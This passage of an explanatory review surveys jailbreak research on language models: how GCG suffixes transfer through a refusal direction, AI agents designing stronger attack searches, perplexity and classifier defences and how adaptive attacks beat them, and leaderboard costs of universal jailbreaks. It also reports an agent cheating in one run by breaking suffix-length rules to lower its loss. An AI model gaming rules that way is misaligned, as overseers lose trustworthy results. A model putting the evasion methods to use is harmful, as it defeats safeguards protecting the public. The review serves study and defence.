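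They also compared 20 open models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close to each other. When two models were very similar, the prompts that were strong against one were always good candidates for attacking the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity helps transfer but isn't necessary for it.

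In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The later steps probably overfitted the suffix to the source models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested a similar reason why image jailbreaks failed to transfer.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They computed 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models and measured their effect on the "refusal direction". To find this direction, v, they averaged a model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. If a request produces activations a without the suffix and a′ with it, the suffix's push away from refusal is

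push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩,

where the brackets denote a dot product, which is larger the further the activations point along v. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, both to other requests and to other models. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix would carry over from one to the other.

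This helps explain why one suffix can work on unrelated requests. If refusal depends largely on one internal signal, a suffix that weakens that signal doesn't need to relate to the topic. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but succeeded on others.

### Suffixes against newer models

Suffixes of this kind rarely work on more recent commercial models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried five GCG suffixes on 100 harmful requests, with 15 attempts per request. The suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests with GPT-3.5, 15% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. Without a suffix, 15 attempts per request succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5% of requests, so the suffixes did no better than the plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step reasoning can't explain the low rate on that model, because Luo and Han had switched it off.

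At least three of the five suffixes came from Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B, and the other two came from the 2023 attack's published code. Suffixes computed on a newer model might do better, but Hofer and colleagues had little success on models from other companies when they tried prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. The injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On larger Qwen models, they succeeded between about 22% and 36% of the time, which fits the finding that attacks transfer best between similar models.

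Despite the low rates, these models are still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Luo and Han found that hand-written templates that disguise a harmful request as part of another task succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. They left the strongest commercial models out of their tests because attacks had almost never succeeded on them in trial runs.

Some newer open models resist GCG even when the attacker has their weights. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG at its original scale succeeded on 77% of requests with a Mistral model but only 5% with Llama-3-8B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. That attack used 100 candidates per step and 200 steps, less than a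 tenth of the original number of evaluations, so a full-scale attack might have succeeded more often.

Tan and colleagues also found that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful, and 62.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged the content of the replies. They concluded that larger models are more robust, but their three models came from three developers with different training methods, so the differences in robustness may have little to do with size.

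### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

As with the text attacks of June 2023, GCG's low success rates may be partly due to a weak search. *Claudini* (March 2026, since updated) shows that the search can still improve a good deal. It gave AI agents the code and results of 33 existing attacks, mostly descendants of GCG, and asked for a better one. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, and used the result to plan the next attempt, for about 100 attempts per run. The agent wrote only the search algorithms, not the attack text.

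The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that other systems can filter them. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 others, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful when the model labelled the request as safe. The best existing attack succeeded on 48% of these requests. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

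In the second experiment, the agent developed algorithms to make three older open models output random sequences of tokens, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then used these algorithms to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing attack with automatically tuned settings. The agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection, so it had found a better general search method rather than one that worked only on a single target.

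Most of the agents' improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. Their few original ideas mainly helped the search escape when it got stuck. Claude's best loss on the random sequences was 0.12 when it started with the full collection of attacks and 2.12 when it started with only GCG.

The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, after running out of real improvements, Claude used longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. This lowered the loss on the training request but didn't help on the held-out ones. All the algorithms need the target's gradients, so an attacker could run them directly only on a model whose weights are available.

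## 2023 to 2026: defences for language models and the lessons from image research

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues warned that image research offered few defences worth copying. They wrote that after years of work, developers still rarely used the methods that make image classifiers robust, such as adversarial training, because these methods need a lot of computing power, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protect only against a narrow class of attacks. Claude's chat interface seemed to screen messages with a separate filter, but Zou and colleagues predicted that attackers would fool such a filter and the model together, as others had done with image detectors.

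### First defences for text

Two months later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) adapted the standard types of image defence to text and tested them against GCG.

Their first defence relies on the fact that GCG suffixes look like gibberish. The filter takes a language model's probability for each token and blocks a prompt of n tokens if the average

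−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

is above a threshold. This average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 10% each, and a 20-token suffix has tokens with a probability of 0.01% each. The request alone scores 2.3 and the suffix alone scores 9.2, but together they average only 5.8, so ordinary text can partly hide the suffix. A second version of the filter therefore checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens.

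The second defence has ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt, which usually drops the suffix. The third splits tokens into smaller pieces at random, because a suffix may depend on an exact sequence of tokens. The last is a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. Adversarial training on images needs fewer than ten gradient steps for each training step, but computing a single GCG suffix can take hours, so Jain and colleagues trained on human-written harmful prompts instead.

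| Defence | Model | GCG success, before and after | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter with windows | Vicuna-7B | 79% → 0% | Blocks 15% of harmless requests |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 79% → 5% | Answer quality about 10% lower |
| Splitting tokens | Vicuna-7B | 79% → 52% | Win rate against a reference model falls from 54% to 48% |
| Training on human-written attacks | Alpaca-7B | 96% → 95% | Win rate falls from 49% to 47% |

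Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack to each of the first three defences. To get past the perplexity filter, they added a loss term that rewards fluent text. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors with a similar combined objective, but GCG could not reliably satisfy both parts. In the best setting, with ten-token suffixes, the attack succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, and only 32% of the suffixes got past the windowed filter. When they gave fluency more weight, the suffix worked less well than no suffix.

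Paraphrasing looked weaker because an attacker can search for an input that makes the paraphraser output the suffix. In a single demonstration, which required the paraphraser's weights, Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduce a ten-token suffix exactly. They also tried to defeat token splitting with suffixes made of separate characters, but these did no better than the original attack on Vicuna.

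"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" (2023) concluded that filtering and preprocessing worked much better for text than they ever had for images, probably because attackers' methods of searching for adversarial text were so weak. It warned that a better search method could quickly change this.

### Cleaning the image first

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, a preprocessing defence developed for image classifiers, against their own image attack. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. When MiniGPT-4 received a harmless image with the 1,225 toxicity prompts, an automated classifier rated 34.8% of its replies as toxic. An attack image with ε = 32/255 raised this to 59.4%. DiffPure lowered the rate to 32.7% with a medium amount of noise, but only to 48.8% with less noise.

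These figures show only that DiffPure stops images computed without taking it into account. Qi and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, which would include the cleaning step in the search, and they acknowledged that one might succeed. When Jain and colleagues reviewed image defences in September 2023, nobody had broken DiffPure, but they cited analyses suggesting that an attack was possible and would just need a lot of computation.

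### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks have since become much stronger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

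The automated attacks in "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) all repeat a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best ones to improve the next proposals. One version used gradients. In another, a language model learned to write attacks through reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. A third kept a pool of attacks and had a language model produce variations of the best ones. "The Attacker Moves Second" also reports on a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

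| Family | Defence | How it works | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
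| Training | StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for AI agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Screens text with a small classifier | Over 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | Over 90% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Screens text with Google's proprietary detector | Over 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 71% |
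| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret checks | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also provide more evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks, because only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks.

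The results support three lessons from image research. The first is to test with adaptive attacks. On a fixed set of known attacks, success rates were as low as 1% against the first two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three. Information about the defence also helped the attack. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with a full one.

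Text detectors can be fooled, just as image detectors could. PIGuard did better than the other filters but still let through most attacks. The search had an advantage because it received each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep secret. But contestants in the human competition also got 123 prompt injections past the filters in the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

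The third lesson is to avoid training only on fixed attacks. The three training-based defences failed in much the same way as image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. Training on fresh attacks at every step worked better for images, but it is hard to do for text while strong attacks take so much compute.

People remained the best attackers. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. But a defence can survive the best automated attack available and still be easy for somebody to break.

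### Where the comparison with images fails

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made the old problem harder to define, solve and measure. They first published the argument in February 2025. It isn't fully independent of the evidence above, because two of the co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote the test of 12 defences and several of the earlier papers that broke image defences.

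Part of their argument is that harm has no formal definition. An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which anyone can check. For jailbreaks, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful, and that model makes mistakes and can be attacked too. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models make the same mistakes. Human judges don't fully solve this, since most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

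Another problem is that attacks on language models have no set limit on how much the input can change. Image researchers needed a limit on pixel changes because a large enough change can alter the image's correct label. A language model should refuse to help build a bomb however the request is worded, so an attacker can use any wording. Zou and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because nobody has to decide whether a change to the text alters its correct label. But without a limit, researchers have no equivalent of "accuracy at ε = 8/255" for comparing defences. They also lose the basis for mathematical guarantees, which cover every input within a stated distance of the original.

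Gradient search is also less reliable on text than it was on images. PGD found better attacks on image classifiers than any person could, so withstanding it was a meaningful test of a defence. Rando and colleagues describe current text searches as close to random, which fits Hofer and colleagues' finding that random swaps worked at least as well as gradient-guided ones on one model. This weakness may be temporary, since the gradient-based algorithms in *Claudini* broke a version of MetaSecAlign.

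Companies can change commercial models without notice, which makes it hard to repeat experiments such as the test of whether attacks transferred to GPT-4.

Rando and colleagues answer four objections:

- **The field has moved from toy problems to real ones.** They agree that attacks on real systems can be worth publishing. But they argue that if researchers can't solve narrow, formal problems, they have little hope of solving vague ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* similarly recommends dividing the problem into parts that researchers can measure.
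- **Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks.** A classifier has to recognise real guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** They accept that this is probably true on average, but most models still produce harmful answers under some attacks. A rare success also matters more as models become more capable.
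- **Several layers of protection may reduce the risk enough.** They agree that such systems protect users, but worry that complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly.

I find the last objection the most convincing, because a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. The reply is mainly about how hard such systems are to evaluate. That is a good reason to be cautious about claims of safety, but it doesn't show that the systems fail.

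### Raising the attacker's cost

Jain and colleagues had proposed limiting attackers by how much computation they can use instead of by the size of the change. This would have made little sense for images, where a single gradient step can be enough. They estimated that GCG needed 100,000 to a million times more computation than image attacks, so a defence that multiplies that amount again could make an attack impractical for many people.

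Companies now use several safeguards at once. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen requests and replies, trained on data generated from written rules about what is allowed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

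Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and ran the full test only on attacks that passed two rounds of screening.

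| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The exact prices depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24. The technical report's more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works, was $206. By that method, breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581 in the four areas where random search succeeded. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological threats on any of the four models. The models ranked in the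 same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound, not the price of a known jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would work. The bound is on how much an attacker would probably have to spend on random combinations of the same techniques, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

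The test also partly addresses the complaint that nobody can define harm. For each request, Timm and colleagues listed the harmful details that a useful answer would contain, and a judge model checked the replies for them. On 600 replies that people had labelled, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The counts for the two weaker models are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous information was accurate.

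Their standard is much easier to meet than that of Nasr and colleagues. They fixed all the attacks in advance and left out GCG and every other method that adapts to the target's responses, because such searches would have taken too many resources at this scale. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. A model could easily pass the first test, which is more informative about casual attackers, and still fail the second, which is better for judging the risk from skilled attackers with time and money.

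According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Access resumed on July 1, after a fix, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. The company could fix the model because it was hosted, but a developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

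Making the best-protected models harder to attack also does little to stop an attacker who can switch to a weaker one. The FAR.AI test covered only models that companies host themselves. Jain and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with an open model can train away its refusals and doesn't need an adversarial example.
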